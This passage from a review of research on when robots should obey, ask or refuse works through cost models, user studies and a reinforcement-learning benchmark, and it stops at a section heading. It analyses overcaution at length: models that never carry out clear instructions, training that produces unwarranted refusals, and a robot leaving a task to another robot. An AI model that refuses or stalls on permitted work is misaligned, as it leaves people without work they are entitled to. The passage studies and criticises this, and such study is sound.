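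The advantage of accepting every refusal is not very robust. In one of Derner's alternative settings, the penalty for refusing a clear instruction is 8 instead of 4. The refusing robot's score would then be 432, worse than the obedient robot's. Derner also tried raising the penalty for an unsafe action to 100, which would strongly favour refusing again. A blocked exit in a crowded building probably justifies that higher penalty, but a slightly untidy aisle doesn't, so using a single setting for all hazards would be a mistake.

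The same costs can show when a robot should ask. Suppose that an instruction is either clear and harmless or unsafe, and that u is the probability that it is unsafe. The expected costs are:

- carry it out: 20u
- ask: (1 − u) + 2u, or 1 + u
- refuse: 4(1 − u)

Asking about an unsafe instruction carries a penalty of 2 because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry it out. Carrying out the instruction has the lowest expected penalty if u, the probability that the instruction is unsafe, is below 1/19 (about 5 per cent). Refusing has the lowest expected penalty if u is above 60 per cent. Between those values, the robot should ask.

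Only 27 per cent of the commands the warehouse robot refuses are hazardous. At that rate, the expected loss is about 5.4 for carrying out the command, 2.9 for refusing and 1.3 for asking. Without further evidence about which refusals are right, the robot should usually ask, "That looks like an emergency exit. Is the door still in use?" This question includes the reason for concern, unlike one about which cash box to steal, so it is less likely to sound like consent, though that is untested.

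### How often robots get it wrong

Derner tested CATWAY on written instructions, without a physical robot. The tests covered households, a production cell and a delivery robot with ten safety rules, including one on emergency exits. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the six model set-ups. But it carried out only 72 per cent of the clear household instructions straight away, and questioned or refused the rest. When the models simply chose between executing, asking and refusing, they carried out 92 per cent straight away. This simpler method was almost as safe, with one unsafe instruction carried out across all six set-ups, and Derner notes that these counts are too small to show which method is safer.

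The 5 per cent in the warehouse example looks optimistic compared with these figures. However, many of the household instructions came in pairs, with a clear instruction closely resembling an ambiguous or unsafe one, so everyday orders are probably easier to judge.

A simpler version of the program shows how caution can make a robot useless. It put the same question to a model ten times and counted how often the model called the instruction clear. In two of the six set-ups, it never carried out a clear instruction. Even when all ten answers were "clear", the program assigned a probability of roughly 4 or 5 per cent to each of the other possibilities, including that the instruction was unsafe. Since the penalty for an unsafe action was 20, asking always had a slightly lower expected penalty than acting. Such a robot would never wrongly refuse those instructions, but workers would have to answer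 a question before it did anything, and they would probably stop reading the questions.

Evidence from real robots is scarcer. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025) tested two NASA robots that looked for hazards while carrying out tasks. One stopped stowing a sample when a person playing an astronaut entered its workspace, and asked for help when the sample fell out of reach. The robots responded appropriately in 10 of 12 trials. In the other two, the robot missed hazards because the lighting altered the colours it used to recognise danger. But every trial included hazards, so the robots had little opportunity to object needlessly.

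*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested large AI models controlling a two-armed robot, but only on harmful or dangerous tasks, so its results can't give a rate of unwarranted refusals either. They do suggest where such refusals might come from. When told to stab whatever wasn't the bread, and the other object was a baby doll, the models refused 69 times before moving, 35 of those times because the doll might be a real infant. One model, when it controlled the arms by setting their joint angles, also refused half the time to put a screwdriver into a toaster, saying that it couldn't verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool.

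Sun and colleagues count the doll refusals as safe behaviour, and most people would not want fewer of them. But the 35 refusals were based on a possibility that turned out to be false. A warehouse robot that is equally unsure about a sack or a coat will refuse harmless tasks for the same reason. A worker can settle this kind of doubt at a glance if the robot says what the object might be.

### How people react to mistakes

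Briggs and Wasylyshyn reported in 2025 that they were collecting data on robots that overlook hazards or refuse without good reason, but they do not appear to have published the results yet. Their next paper, *Beyond Justification* (2026), instead proposes that refusals may seem more trustworthy if they include "constructive elaborations", which presumably means something like offering to put the pallet elsewhere. Such an offer could also make an unwarranted refusal less disruptive, because the pallet would at least leave the loading bay.

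Other recent experiments concern robot errors rather than refusals. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with a Pepper robot. People became more suspicious of it when it made errors, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner. A robot that refuses politely, fluently and wrongly would probably raise similar suspicion, but the experiment studied errors in general.

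*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines something closer to a refusal without a reason. In the study, 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before and after each video, they bet two dollars on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and said how confident they were. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 to +5.

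In one video, the arm moved towards the bottle, froze for 15 seconds and returned to its resting position, which lowered the score by 2.46 points. The score fell by only 0.67 when the arm smoothly threw away a stapler instead of the bottle. It didn't fall at all when the arm threw away a reusable flask, and 42 per cent of viewers thought that the robot had succeeded. The evidence that the type of failure mattered is weak after correction for multiple tests, but the pattern is worrying for designers of cautious robots. A robot that silently declines to move a pallet looks much like the arm that froze, while one that confidently puts the pallet in front of an exit looks as if it is working. Explaining the refusal aloud might change that impression, but Violette and colleagues did not test this.

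Research on automated alarms separates two ways of depending on a system. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means carrying on when it is silent. For a robot, compliance would be accepting its refusals, and reliance would be assuming an order is safe because the robot said "Okay". Unwarranted refusals would probably mainly reduce compliance, and missed hazards would mainly reduce reliance. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) reports an experiment in which 68 people monitored simulated drones using a collision warning system prone to either false alarms or misses. Earlier studies had found that false alarms and misses affect compliance and reliance differently, but had not established whether this was due to trust or to one error being easier to notice.

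In a warehouse, workers notice every unwarranted refusal because the pallet is still there. But the two hazards that the robot misses may go unnoticed for months, until somebody needs the exit. Workers may therefore trust the robot's refusals too little and its "Okay" too much.

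## A firefighting robot with a more urgent task: refusal and team coordination

When a robot declines an order because another task is more urgent, the order itself may have nothing wrong with it, unlike the order to block the emergency exit. The speaker still needs the task done and now has to find another way or another time.

### More important work, or somebody else's

The nurse robot has to rank two of its own responsibilities when it leaves a request for water to attend a cardiac arrest, but the cleaning robot that leaves a spill to another robot has to compare itself with that robot. Slavkovik and colleagues allow it to decline the task if it believes the other robot can do it, is more responsible for it and will do it within a reasonable time.

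The nurse example shows why the time condition matters. The patient in cardiac arrest has his own robot, but it isn't close by. If the nurse robot had considered only whose job it was to help him, it would have fetched the water and left him to the other robot.

The cleaning robot's refusal is harder to defend. It relies on a schedule that somebody probably wrote before the spill, and the other robot may not arrive until the evening or may have broken down. If each robot leaves the floor to the other, the floor stays wet and someone could slip. Before declining, the robot should at least ask the other one whether and when it is coming, then tell the person who reported the spill.

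Many requests are harder to rank than a cardiac arrest and a glass of water. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) propose ranking requests by the values of the people involved. In their example, a robot is guiding Alice, who is in a hurry and has a small child with her, to a bathroom when Bob, an elderly man, interrupts to ask for the pharmacy. Both have told the robot, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much precedence various groups should get. Bob gives people with small children a 5 and elderly people a 4, so by his own ranking Alice goes first. Alice's ranking gives the same result, with 7 points for her child and her hurry against 2 for Bob's age. If the two rankings don't produce an agreement, the robot uses a default rule such as first come, first served.

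The idea that the person who has to wait would accept the decision by his own standards is attractive, but the robot keeps each user's circumstances private, so Bob may never learn why he had to wait. Personal rankings also seem the wrong basis in a warehouse, because a pallet's urgency depends on when the lorry leaves, not on what the workers think of one another.

### "I'm busy" in a burning building

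*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react when a robot declines a task because it has a more urgent one. The paper shares its main title with the benchmark about the overloaded crate but is a separate study. Thirty-eight people, 14 in person and 24 online, played a computer game in which they searched a burning building with a robot teammate. They could put out half of the fires alone and needed the robot for the rest. Between these joint tasks, the robot searched by itself and was sometimes out of sight.

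Halfway through the game, the player needed help with a fire, but the robot declined because it was helping someone else get out, which the player couldn't see. Nineteen players read only "I'm busy," while the other 19 read that the robot couldn't come right now because it first had to help someone evacuate the building. The robot came to help after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for both groups.

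Nine times during the game, players were asked on screen to rate their trust in the robot from 1 to 10. The fifth question came just after the refusal.

| Average trust (1 to 10) | "I'm busy" | Explained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal (question 4) | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it (question 5) | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game (question 9) | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, which was more than three points in both groups. By the end of the game, players who had read the explanation had regained almost all of the lost trust, while the others had regained about half. The final gap of 1.68 points was statistically significant (p = 0.026). The paper gives no standard effect size, but its test statistic implies that a randomly chosen player who had read the explanation would have higher final trust than a randomly chosen player who had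 not about 71 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

Webb, Huang and colleagues suggest that the immediate emotional reaction to rejection may be separate from the more considered judgement that follows. Alternatively, the players may have been unable to check the explanation when they read it, and found it more believable only when the robot returned 30 seconds later, consistent with what it had said.

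### How far the result goes

The results were weaker on a second measure, the 20-question version of the Trust Perception Scale, which players filled in before and after the game. Scores fell from 70.6 to 64.2 in the group that read "I'm busy" and from 72.2 to 66.4 in the group that read an explanation. The first fall was just statistically significant and the second was not, which the researchers take as further evidence that the explanation helped. But the two falls differ by only about half a point, so the questionnaire provides little support for any difference between the groups. The significance tests also treat each player's earlier and later answers as if they came from different people, which makes the results less reliable. Ratings on two items, the robot's integrity and whether it acts as part of the team, rose after the explained refusal and fell after the unexplained one.

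The experiment also can't show which part of the explanation helped. Both messages gave a priority reason, but "I'm busy" gave no detail. The longer message was more polite, gave a reason few people would object to, and implied with the word "first" that the robot would come afterwards. Testing a message such as "I'm busy, back in 30 seconds" would have shown whether players cared about the reason or mainly wanted to know that help was coming.

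The reason a robot gives probably affects how people respond. In *Trust Violations Due to Error or Choice*, the partner's admission that it had chosen the risky route lowered ratings of its benevolence further, from 3.2 just after the explosion to 2.7 on a five-point scale. That partner had put speed ahead of the participant's safety, whereas the firefighting robot prioritised another person's safety over the participant's fire. User studies cited by Reichert and colleagues similarly found that people accept an interruption better if it is presented as helping another user. Workers will probably be less patient with a robot that says it is "optimising throughput" than with one that is helping somebody out of a burning building.

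Finally, players had to use the robot for some fires whether they trusted it or not. The study therefore can't show whether lower trust would have led anyone to stop calling the robot, or whether the explanation helped the team put out fires faster. The robot also refused only once. Players might have become less willing to accept the explanation if the robot had been evacuating someone every time they called.

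### Enough trust for the next task

An unexplained refusal that leaves trust at 6.21 instead of 8.11 is not necessarily a problem for the team. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that a team should aim for *satisficing* trust, meaning trust that is good enough for the task at hand. Fully restoring trust may be unnecessary, and it can be harmful if people come to rely on the robot too much. It can also be insufficient, because the next task may require more trust than the team had to begin with. A firefighter might need only modest trust to let a robot map an empty building, but far more to enter a room expecting it to follow.

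When a team doesn't have enough trust for a task, it can try to build more or change the task so that it requires less trust. Webb and Hunt suggest giving people more control over the robot for a while or reassigning the work. This seems especially useful just after a refusal. In the game, average trust was below 5 in both groups at that point, which is when a real firefighter would have to decide whether to wait or get out. An explanation that restores trust several minutes later comes too late for that decision. It would help immediately if the robot said, "If I'm not back in one minute, leave," because the firefighter's life would no longer depend on the robot's return.

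In this chapter, Webb and Hunt say that a robot choosing between its assigned task and helping to evacuate a civilian should ideally pass the decision to a human teammate, but the robot in the firefighting game decided by itself. Asking takes time that the civilian may not have, and the teammate may be able to see only her own fire. It is probably better to follow another of Webb and Hunt's suggestions and agree before the mission on what the robot may decide alone. If the team has already agreed that evacuations come first, the robot can act at once and report what it is doing.

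People may trust a robot more when it gives them a say. Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, had a Pepper robot approach 20 seated people who were working on a puzzle. To do its task, the robot had to cross a line marking their personal space. Asking permission increased trust, while explaining why it needed to come closer had no significant effect. The study was small and the robot wasn't refusing anything, but the result supports offering a teammate options as well as an explanation.

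Robots also need a way to notice that trust has fallen. Webb and Hunt asked players about their trust in the firefighting game, but they rule out pop-up questions on real missions, where they would be unwelcome. They hope to use signs such as how closely a person's movements match the robot's. In their earlier experiment, 22 people searched a room with two wheeled robots, and some lost contact with the robots partway through. One participant complained that a robot hadn't come to help and concluded, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." The robot had only gone silent, but a teammate who hears nothing can't tell whether it has refused.

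### What a teammate needs in order to replan

When a robot refuses a task because it has a more urgent one, a teammate has to decide whether to wait, get the task done another way, or argue. To choose well, they need to know whether the robot has dropped the task or delayed it, when it will be free, who else could do the task, and what would change its decision.

Ordinary busy messages often leave out even the first of these. In the experiment *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a robot fetches pipes for a person. If the person asks for another pipe while the robot is moving, it answers, "I must finish my current action before processing a new request." The person can't tell from this whether the robot will remember the request or they have to repeat it. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes second requests that arrive while the robot is still carrying out the first,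 and a robot fails if it forgets one.

A promised time is useful only if the robot can keep it. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) illustrates this with an imaginary robot called Bobby, which at first drops every errand whenever it gets a new one. After a software update, Bobby keeps its commitments for longer, but it puts off each task until just before the deadline and comes home without the ingredients for dinner. Later, it starts a three-hour clean at noon and so misses the shopping it was due to do at two. A robot therefore has to check a time against its other commitments before promising it, and check later orders against that promise.

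This example uses invented numbers to show how much each piece of information helps. At 13:50, a worker loading a lorry asks a robot to bring a pallet, which would take the robot five minutes. The robot is moving frozen food into a cold store and will finish at 14:10. A second robot is free and could deliver the pallet eight minutes after the worker calls it. The worker could also fetch the pallet himself with a hand truck in 25 minutes.

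| Robot's answer | What the worker does | Pallet arrives | Delay | Worker's time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't" | Fetches it himself | 14:15 | 20 min | 25 min |
| "Not now" | Waits ten minutes, then fetches it himself | 14:25 | 30 min | 35 min |
| "Not before 14:10" | Does other work until the robot comes | 14:15 | 20 min | 0 min |
| "Not before 14:10, but the second robot is free" | Spends a minute calling the second robot | 13:59 | 4 min | 1 min |

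The delay is measured from 13:55, when the pallet would have arrived if the robot had agreed at once. "Not now" is more accurate than "I can't", but it delays the worker ten minutes longer because it encourages him to wait without telling him how long. If the lorry leaves at 14:20, the pallet misses it. The pallet would have arrived in time if the worker had waited ten more minutes, but he had no way of knowing that.

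Adding the time saves the worker 25 minutes of labour, though the pallet arrives no sooner than it would by hand truck. Mentioning the second robot also cuts the delay by 16 minutes. Neither improvement required the robot to say why it was busy.

These savings depend on the robot being right. If it doesn't finish until 14:25, the worker who relied on 14:10 gets his pallet at 14:30 and would have done better with the hand truck. The robot should tell him as soon as it expects to be late. It should also reserve the second robot for him, or two workers may both set out to use it.

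The reason becomes important when there is no good alternative. Suppose that the second robot is busy too and the lorry leaves at 14:05. If the robot says, "I'm moving frozen food that has to be in the cold store by 14:20," the worker can see that it has ten minutes to spare, tell it about the lorry and ask it to bring the pallet first. Whether he may insist if it still declines depends on his authority. Slavkovik and colleagues want a robot that refuses because of a more urgent task to give enough detail about its hierarchy of responsibilities. The worker probably needs only the deadline, but a supervisor reviewing the log may want the full ranking.

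### The cost of talking

Saying that the second robot is free takes about four seconds. The explanation is well worth that time in a warehouse, but a few seconds may be too long in a fire or a resuscitation. Programs that plan a robot's actions tend to ignore this delay. *Timing the Message* (2025) notes that even models that consider the timing of communication treat speaking as instantaneous or as a single step. Planning this way gives a robot no reason to choose a short answer over a long one.

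*Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025) describes how the problem arose with a robotic crash cart, which holds emergency medical supplies. Teams practised treating a patient while a hidden operator made the cart speak or flash its lights. In pilot sessions, the cart said "Kindly open drawer 1", and people rummaged through the drawers while waiting for it to finish, so the researchers cut the phrase to "Drawer 1". The 84 participants in the main study found the cart most useful when it spoke the drawer numbers and used lights for reminders about medication. A refusal could also put the useful part first: "Robot two is free. I'm busy till 14:10."

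Even short messages can do harm. In *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication* (2023), people played a fast ball game beside a robot, and spoken communication reduced both the team's performance and people's sense of safety. The robot often spoke just before a sudden movement, which may partly explain these results.

Explaining a refusal takes time, and people may not believe the reason. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compared robots that told people what to do with robots that explained their own behaviour. The instructions worked better, and many participants doubted that the explanations were true. This fits the firefighting game, where the explanation had little effect at first. Under time pressure, a robot could give the time and the alternative immediately, then explain its reason once the rush is over,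 although none of these studies tested that order.

### Whom to tell

A delayed task can affect people who didn't request it. The lorry driver is also waiting for the pallet, and perhaps a shop is too. But if the robot announced every delay to everyone, people would soon stop listening.

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* offers a rule for deciding when a member of a team should tell the others that a task has ended. It should speak if

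τ × C(miss) > C(talk)

where τ is the probability that the others don't already know, C(miss) is the cost if they remain unaware, and C(talk) is the cost of telling them. Simulated pilots that use this rule don't report passing each waypoint when visibility is good, since the others can see it and little depends on it. They do report enemy tanks, because the cost of missing one is so high.

The robot can also use the rule for delays, applying it to each person separately. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the lorry driver doesn't know about a 20-minute delay, and that not knowing would waste ten minutes of his time. The expected loss is 540 seconds, so a five-second message is worthwhile. A packer who can see that the robot is busy, and would lose 20 seconds at most, doesn't need a message. The nurse robot should tell the patient who asked for water about the delay, even though the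 request is minor, because he might otherwise get out of bed to fetch it and fall. It can call for help with the cardiac arrest first, then send the patient's request to a human nurse as it moves, without delaying its response to the emergency.

Some people should hear about the delay but not the full reason. *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain* (2024) describes a care home in which one resident falls just before a caregiver is due to help another with a shower. The second resident becomes anxious when her routine changes, so the caregiver sends a robot to tell her that an emergency has delayed the shower. When she asks what happened, the robot must not tell her who fell, even if it knows. It can still tell her when the caregiver expects to arrive, which may calm her more than the name would. The robot has also interrupted its round of refilling everyone's water,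 so other residents are waiting too, and some may need to know when it will be back.

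## A robot asked to lift an overloaded crate: learning to refuse, ask or offer an alternative

*When Robots Say No*, a benchmark paper by Dmytro Kuzmenko and Nadiya Shvai (2025), describes a supervisor telling a robot to carry a crate that exceeds its rated load. Suppose the limit is 50 kilograms, the crate weighs 62, and the robot could lift it but might drop it.

"I'm not strong enough" would then be false, and the safety limit would be the true reason for refusing. After hearing either reason, the supervisor can take out a few boxes or fetch a dolly. But the reason she hears affects what she expects to happen if the robot tries anyway. A robot that is too weak will strain and leave the crate on the floor, so she may see no harm in letting it try. If the robot can raise the crate but not hold it steady, it could drop the 62-kilogram load on somebody.

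The constructive refusal in the paper begins "I cannot lift this safely" and offers a dolly. This is accurate, but a supervisor who misses the word "safely" in a noisy warehouse may think the robot can't lift the crate at all. The robot could say instead, "That's 12 kilos over my limit and I might drop it. Shall I bring a dolly?" The supervisor then knows how much to take out if there is no dolly, and that the robot might drop the crate if she insists.

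To say that a crate is too heavy, the robot has to know its weight. If it is guessing from the crate's size, it might do better to ask. Kuzmenko and Shvai built a benchmark to test whether robots can learn when to obey, when to refuse and when to ask.

### Seven actions and an uncertain risk

The benchmark, called the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, is a computer simulation. A simulated person gives a robot a series of commands, some safe and some risky, and the robot responds to each with one of seven actions:

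1. It complies.
2. It refuses without a reason.
3. It refuses with a neutral explanation.
4. It refuses with an explanation that expresses concern, which Kuzmenko and Shvai call an empathic refusal.
5. It refuses and offers a safe alternative (a constructive refusal).
6. It asks for clarification.
7. It proposes an alternative without refusing first.

The robot can refuse constructively ("No, but I can bring a dolly") or propose an alternative ("Let's use the dolly instead"). The proposal sounds friendlier, but a supervisor who turns it down may not realise that the robot still objects to lifting the crate.

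The robot never sees the true risk of a command. It sees an estimate:

estimated risk = true risk + random error

The typical size of the error is σ (its standard deviation), and each request for clarification halves σ. The benchmark also calculates a threshold for refusing:

threshold = 0.5 + a × (1 − trust) + b × (1 − mood)

The simulated person's trust and mood affect the threshold, and a and b set how strongly. A simple robot can refuse whenever the estimated risk exceeds the threshold. Trained robots receive the threshold but don't have to follow it. The benchmark uses the threshold and the true risk to determine whether a refusal was justified.

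After each command, the person's trust changes:

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + s − v + e

λ is the share of trust that fades at every step. A safe outcome adds s, a safety violation subtracts v, and an explained refusal adds e. A similar formula updates the person's mood, which improves after an empathic or constructive refusal and worsens after a plain one.

### One step with the crate

The numbers in this example are invented. The true risk of lifting the crate is 0.70, but the robot estimates it at 0.58. The supervisor's trust is 0.6 and her mood is 0.5, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. The threshold for refusing is therefore 0.5 + 0.08 + 0.05, or 0.63. A robot that follows this threshold lifts the crate because its estimate is below 0.63, but it would have refused if it had known the true risk.

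If σ is 0.2, the robot has a 36 per cent chance of making this mistake. Asking one question reduces the chance to 24 per cent, and asking two reduces it to 8 per cent. These reductions are probably too optimistic, because the benchmark assumes every question gets a useful answer. A supervisor who replies "It's fine, just lift it" hasn't told the robot anything about the weight, and may take the question as a sign that the robot is willing to lift the crate.

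Suppose trust starts at 0.60 and a λ of 0.05 reduces it to 0.57 before anything else is added or subtracted. If the robot refuses and explains why, the safe outcome adds 0.03 and the explanation adds 0.04, so trust rises to 0.64. This assumes that a refusal without harm counts as a safe outcome. If the robot lifts the crate and drops it, the violation subtracts 0.30 and trust falls to 0.27.

Robots in the benchmark learn by trying to maximize their reward. They gain reward for making progress on the task, explaining a refusal, refusing empathically or constructively, proposing an alternative, and refusing a command that is actually risky. They lose reward for safety violations, blame, refusing, asking, and letting trust leave a target range. The penalty for safety violations has the largest weight, followed by task progress and then the social terms.

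The table uses invented weights: 2 for completing the task, −5 for a violation, −0.3 for refusing, 0.1 for explaining, 0.1 for an empathic or constructive style, and 0.4 for refusing a risky command. It leaves out the trust and blame terms and uses an assumed 50% chance that lifting a dangerous crate ends in a violation.

| What the robot does | Dangerous crate | Harmless crate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts it | −1.5 on average | 2.0 |
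| Refuses without a reason | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Refuses with a neutral explanation | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Refuses empathically or constructively | 0.3 | −0.1 |

If the robot could only refuse without giving a reason, refusing would score higher than lifting when the chance that the crate is dangerous is above 59 per cent. The bonuses for an empathic or constructive refusal lower that threshold to 54 per cent, so the robot will also refuse crates with a 54 to 59 per cent chance of being dangerous, which it would otherwise have lifted.

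The style bonus is also the same for expressing worry as for offering a dolly. The supervisor would hardly value the two equally, since only the dolly helps move the crate.

### What 54 people thought of the refusals

Kuzmenko and Shvai studied how people react to refusals by asking 54 people, mostly in Ukraine and aged 18 to 24, to read ten short scenarios. In each, someone gave a robot a clearly risky command in a place such as a hospital, laboratory or warehouse. Each participant saw the robot obey, refuse empathically or refuse constructively, with the response picked at random. In the crate scenario, the empathic robot said it was worried that the lift was unsafe and could harm it or others.

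On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average trust was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused empathically and 6.20 when it refused constructively. They considered the constructive refusals safest and the empathic ones most empathic. Kuzmenko and Shvai call constructive refusals the most trustworthy, but the 0.09 difference from empathic refusals is tiny, and they report no significance test for it.

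The gap of more than three points between obeying and refusing is much more convincing, and it matches the result of the experiment on the blocked emergency exit. But both refusals gave safety as the reason and no participant saw a plain "No", so the study can't show that explaining a refusal raises trust. People may simply have been relieved that the robot didn't lift the crate. Webb, Huang and colleagues came closer to testing this when they compared "I'm busy" with a fuller explanation in the firefighting game, but their robot had a more urgent task and wasn't objecting to the order.

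All ten commands were risky, so participants never saw a robot refuse without good reason. They might have rated a robot well below 6 if it had declined to lift a light crate, even if it had kindly offered a dolly.

These gaps matter because Kuzmenko and Shvai say they used the ratings to estimate how each style of refusal affects trust and mood in the simulation. However, the published trust formula has a bonus for neutral explanations and the mood formula has a penalty for plain refusals, though participants saw neither neutral explanations nor plain refusals. Participants also rated how empathetic the robot was, but not their own mood. At least some of the numbers in these formulas must therefore rest on assumptions.

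### Safer robots that refuse more

Kuzmenko and Shvai trained their robots with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common method in which software tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. They compared four versions: standard PPO, PPO with a memory of earlier steps, PPO with a filter that stops the robot from obeying when the risk is high (masked PPO), and PPO that penalises violations beyond a set limit (Lagrangian PPO).

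Their main measure of good judgement is F1, which combines *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the share of the robot's refusals that were justified. Recall is the share of commands deserving refusal that the robot refused.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if the robot should refuse 20 commands and it refuses 20, and 16 of those refusals are justified, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8.

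The researchers tested each version in conditions like those in training and then in stress tests, which introduced three new types of simulated person and changed settings such as the errors in the risk estimates and the chance that a risky command would cause harm. Each cell of the table gives the figure for training-like conditions first, then the figure for the stress tests.

| Version | Risky commands ending in harm | Refusals per episode | F1 | Trust (0 to 1) |
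|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 1.7%, 9.9% | 14.2, 27.9 | 0.81, 0.69 | 0.94, 0.46 |
| PPO with memory | 1.9%, 11.4% | 16.6, 25.5 | 0.79, 0.63 | 0.97, 0.56 |
| Masked PPO | 1.3%, 8.3% | 15.6, 31.2 | 0.79, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.58 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1.5%, 8.9% | 16.9, 30.1 | 0.77, 0.70 | 0.97, 0.46 |

Masked PPO did best under stress, but compared with ordinary conditions, it refused twice as often and caused harm about six times as often. Kuzmenko and Shvai write in their abstract that masking "eliminates" unsafe compliance, which their figures contradict. They don't specify whether the mask relies on the robot's estimate of the crate's weight. If it does, it can't stop the robot from lifting a heavy crate that looks light, because it blocks only the dangers it detects.

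The 8.3 per cent figure understates how often the robot obeyed risky commands, because it leaves out the times when obeying happened to end well. In a separate test, a robot that obeyed every command scored only 70.2 per cent.

Kuzmenko and Shvai suggest that masked PPO may suit homes, and that a more conservative method such as Lagrangian PPO may suit warehouses and hospitals. Their stress tests don't support this division, because masked PPO was the more conservative of the two. It refused slightly more often than Lagrangian PPO and caused slightly less harm.

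### How training produces over-refusal

Training can make a robot refuse too often even in ordinary conditions. In one comparison, a robot trained with PPO refused 19.2 times per episode, and 78 per cent of its refusals were justified. A robot following a rule to refuse whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold refused 10.6 times, and 91 per cent were justified. The trained robot therefore made about four unwarranted refusals per episode, compared with about one under the rule. However, it was much safer, with 0.5 per cent of risky commands ending in harm, compared with 25.8 per cent under the rule.

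Both robots had an F1 of 0.75, but one lets people get hurt and the other regularly leaves harmless crates on the floor. A benchmark should therefore report the two kinds of mistake separately. It should also keep risky commands as rare as they are in a real warehouse.

A robot that faces severe penalties from the start of training may learn to refuse before it learns to do the work. To reduce this risk, Kuzmenko and Shvai start the violation penalty at 60 per cent of its full weight and raise it gradually over the first 30 per cent of training. Without this gradual increase, an agent trained with standard PPO refused 16.7 times per episode instead of 14.2 and caused slightly less harm.

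Asking and proposing alternatives made a much bigger difference. When the researchers removed both actions, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.46 and harm rose from 1.7 to 5.0 per cent. The robot still refused 13.0 times per episode, nearly as often as before, but it was refusing the wrong commands. If its precision and recall were equal, more than half of its refusals were unwarranted and it missed more than half of the commands it should have refused.

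The most likely explanation is that the robot could no longer improve its risk estimates by asking. Before the change, a command that deserved refusal had a 94 per cent chance of getting a higher risk estimate than one that didn't, compared with 85 per cent afterwards. But the researchers removed asking and suggesting alternatives together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. They also acknowledge that they modelled these actions without showing them to participants, so the largest effect in the benchmark depends on assumptions about how people respond to them.

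In a warehouse, too many questions could be as irritating as too many refusals. *If It's Safe, Don't Ask* (Leusmann, Schömbs and colleagues, 2026) proposes involving users in risky robot behaviours to reduce frustration. For the crate, this could mean that the robot asks about the weight only if a plausible answer would change what it does. If the robot can tell that the weight is between 20 and 30 kilograms, it should lift the crate without asking.

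### A threshold that may point the wrong way

Kuzmenko and Shvai write that low trust or a bad mood raises the threshold, "biasing toward refusal". Their formula does raise the threshold, but that should make refusals rarer. In the crate example, the robot lifted the crate because the estimated risk of 0.58 was below the threshold of 0.63. If the supervisor had trusted the robot completely and been in a perfect mood, the threshold would have been 0.50 and the robot would have refused.

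The rest of the paper supports this reading. It calls the threshold a "risk tolerance", and under its simplest rule the robot refuses when the estimated risk is above that threshold. Two of the stress tests, including one called "distrusting user", make the trust weight negative, so that the threshold falls as trust falls. Low trust would then lead to more refusals, as the paper describes.

The published results don't show whether the formula or the sentence is correct. A rule with the changing threshold produced 10.7 refusals per episode, and the rule with a fixed threshold produced 10.6. The code might show which is correct, but it doesn't appear to be available yet, as the benchmark's project page is open to contributions only "once the repository link is live". The simplest explanation is a wrong sign in the formula, since subtracting the trust and mood terms would make the formula match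 the sentence.

Correcting the sign would leave a more basic problem, which is that whether a refusal counts as justified would still depend on the supervisor's trust and mood, even though neither changes how dangerous the crate is to the person standing beside it. The published formula makes the robot take more risks when the supervisor is irritable, while the corrected one would make it refuse more, which may irritate her further.

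This also affects the paper's conclusion that emotional cues are essential for user acceptance. Kuzmenko and Shvai base it on the finding that robots did worse when they couldn't see the person's mood, with F1 falling from 0.81 to 0.76. But the users in these tests were simulated, and Kuzmenko and Shvai had made mood part of what counts as a justified refusal, so the result can't show what real users would accept. A robot should consider a supervisor's mood when choosing its words, but it is much harder to see why her mood should affect whether it lifts the crate.

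### How much trust is enough?

The benchmark penalises both too little and too much trust, which is sensible if the aim is calibrated trust. Its target is 0.70, plus or minus 0.10. All four trained robots missed this range in both sets of tests. Trust was too high in ordinary conditions (0.94 to 0.99) and too low under stress (0.46 to 0.58).

The penalty seems to have had little effect. When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed it from standard PPO, trust rose from 0.94 to 0.99, F1 stayed at 0.81 and harm fell slightly. They conclude that the penalty is optional.

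The trust target may be more of a problem than the high trust scores. Kuzmenko and Shvai set it by averaging all the trust ratings in their study, including those for robots that obeyed dangerous commands. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' trust was about 0.31 for the obedient robots and 0.85 to 0.87 for those that refused. The average depends on how often the researchers showed each response. Because it is lower than the ratings for robots that refused, the simulation penalises a robot for being trusted as much as real people trusted those robots.

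The target for trust should depend on the robot's reliability. A robot that handles 95 per cent of commands correctly may deserve trust of about 0.95, far more than one that handles only half of them correctly. A better penalty would use the gap between the person's trust and the robot's measured reliability. The simulation could calculate this gap easily, because it has the true risk of every command.

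### Rewarding trust instead of true reasons

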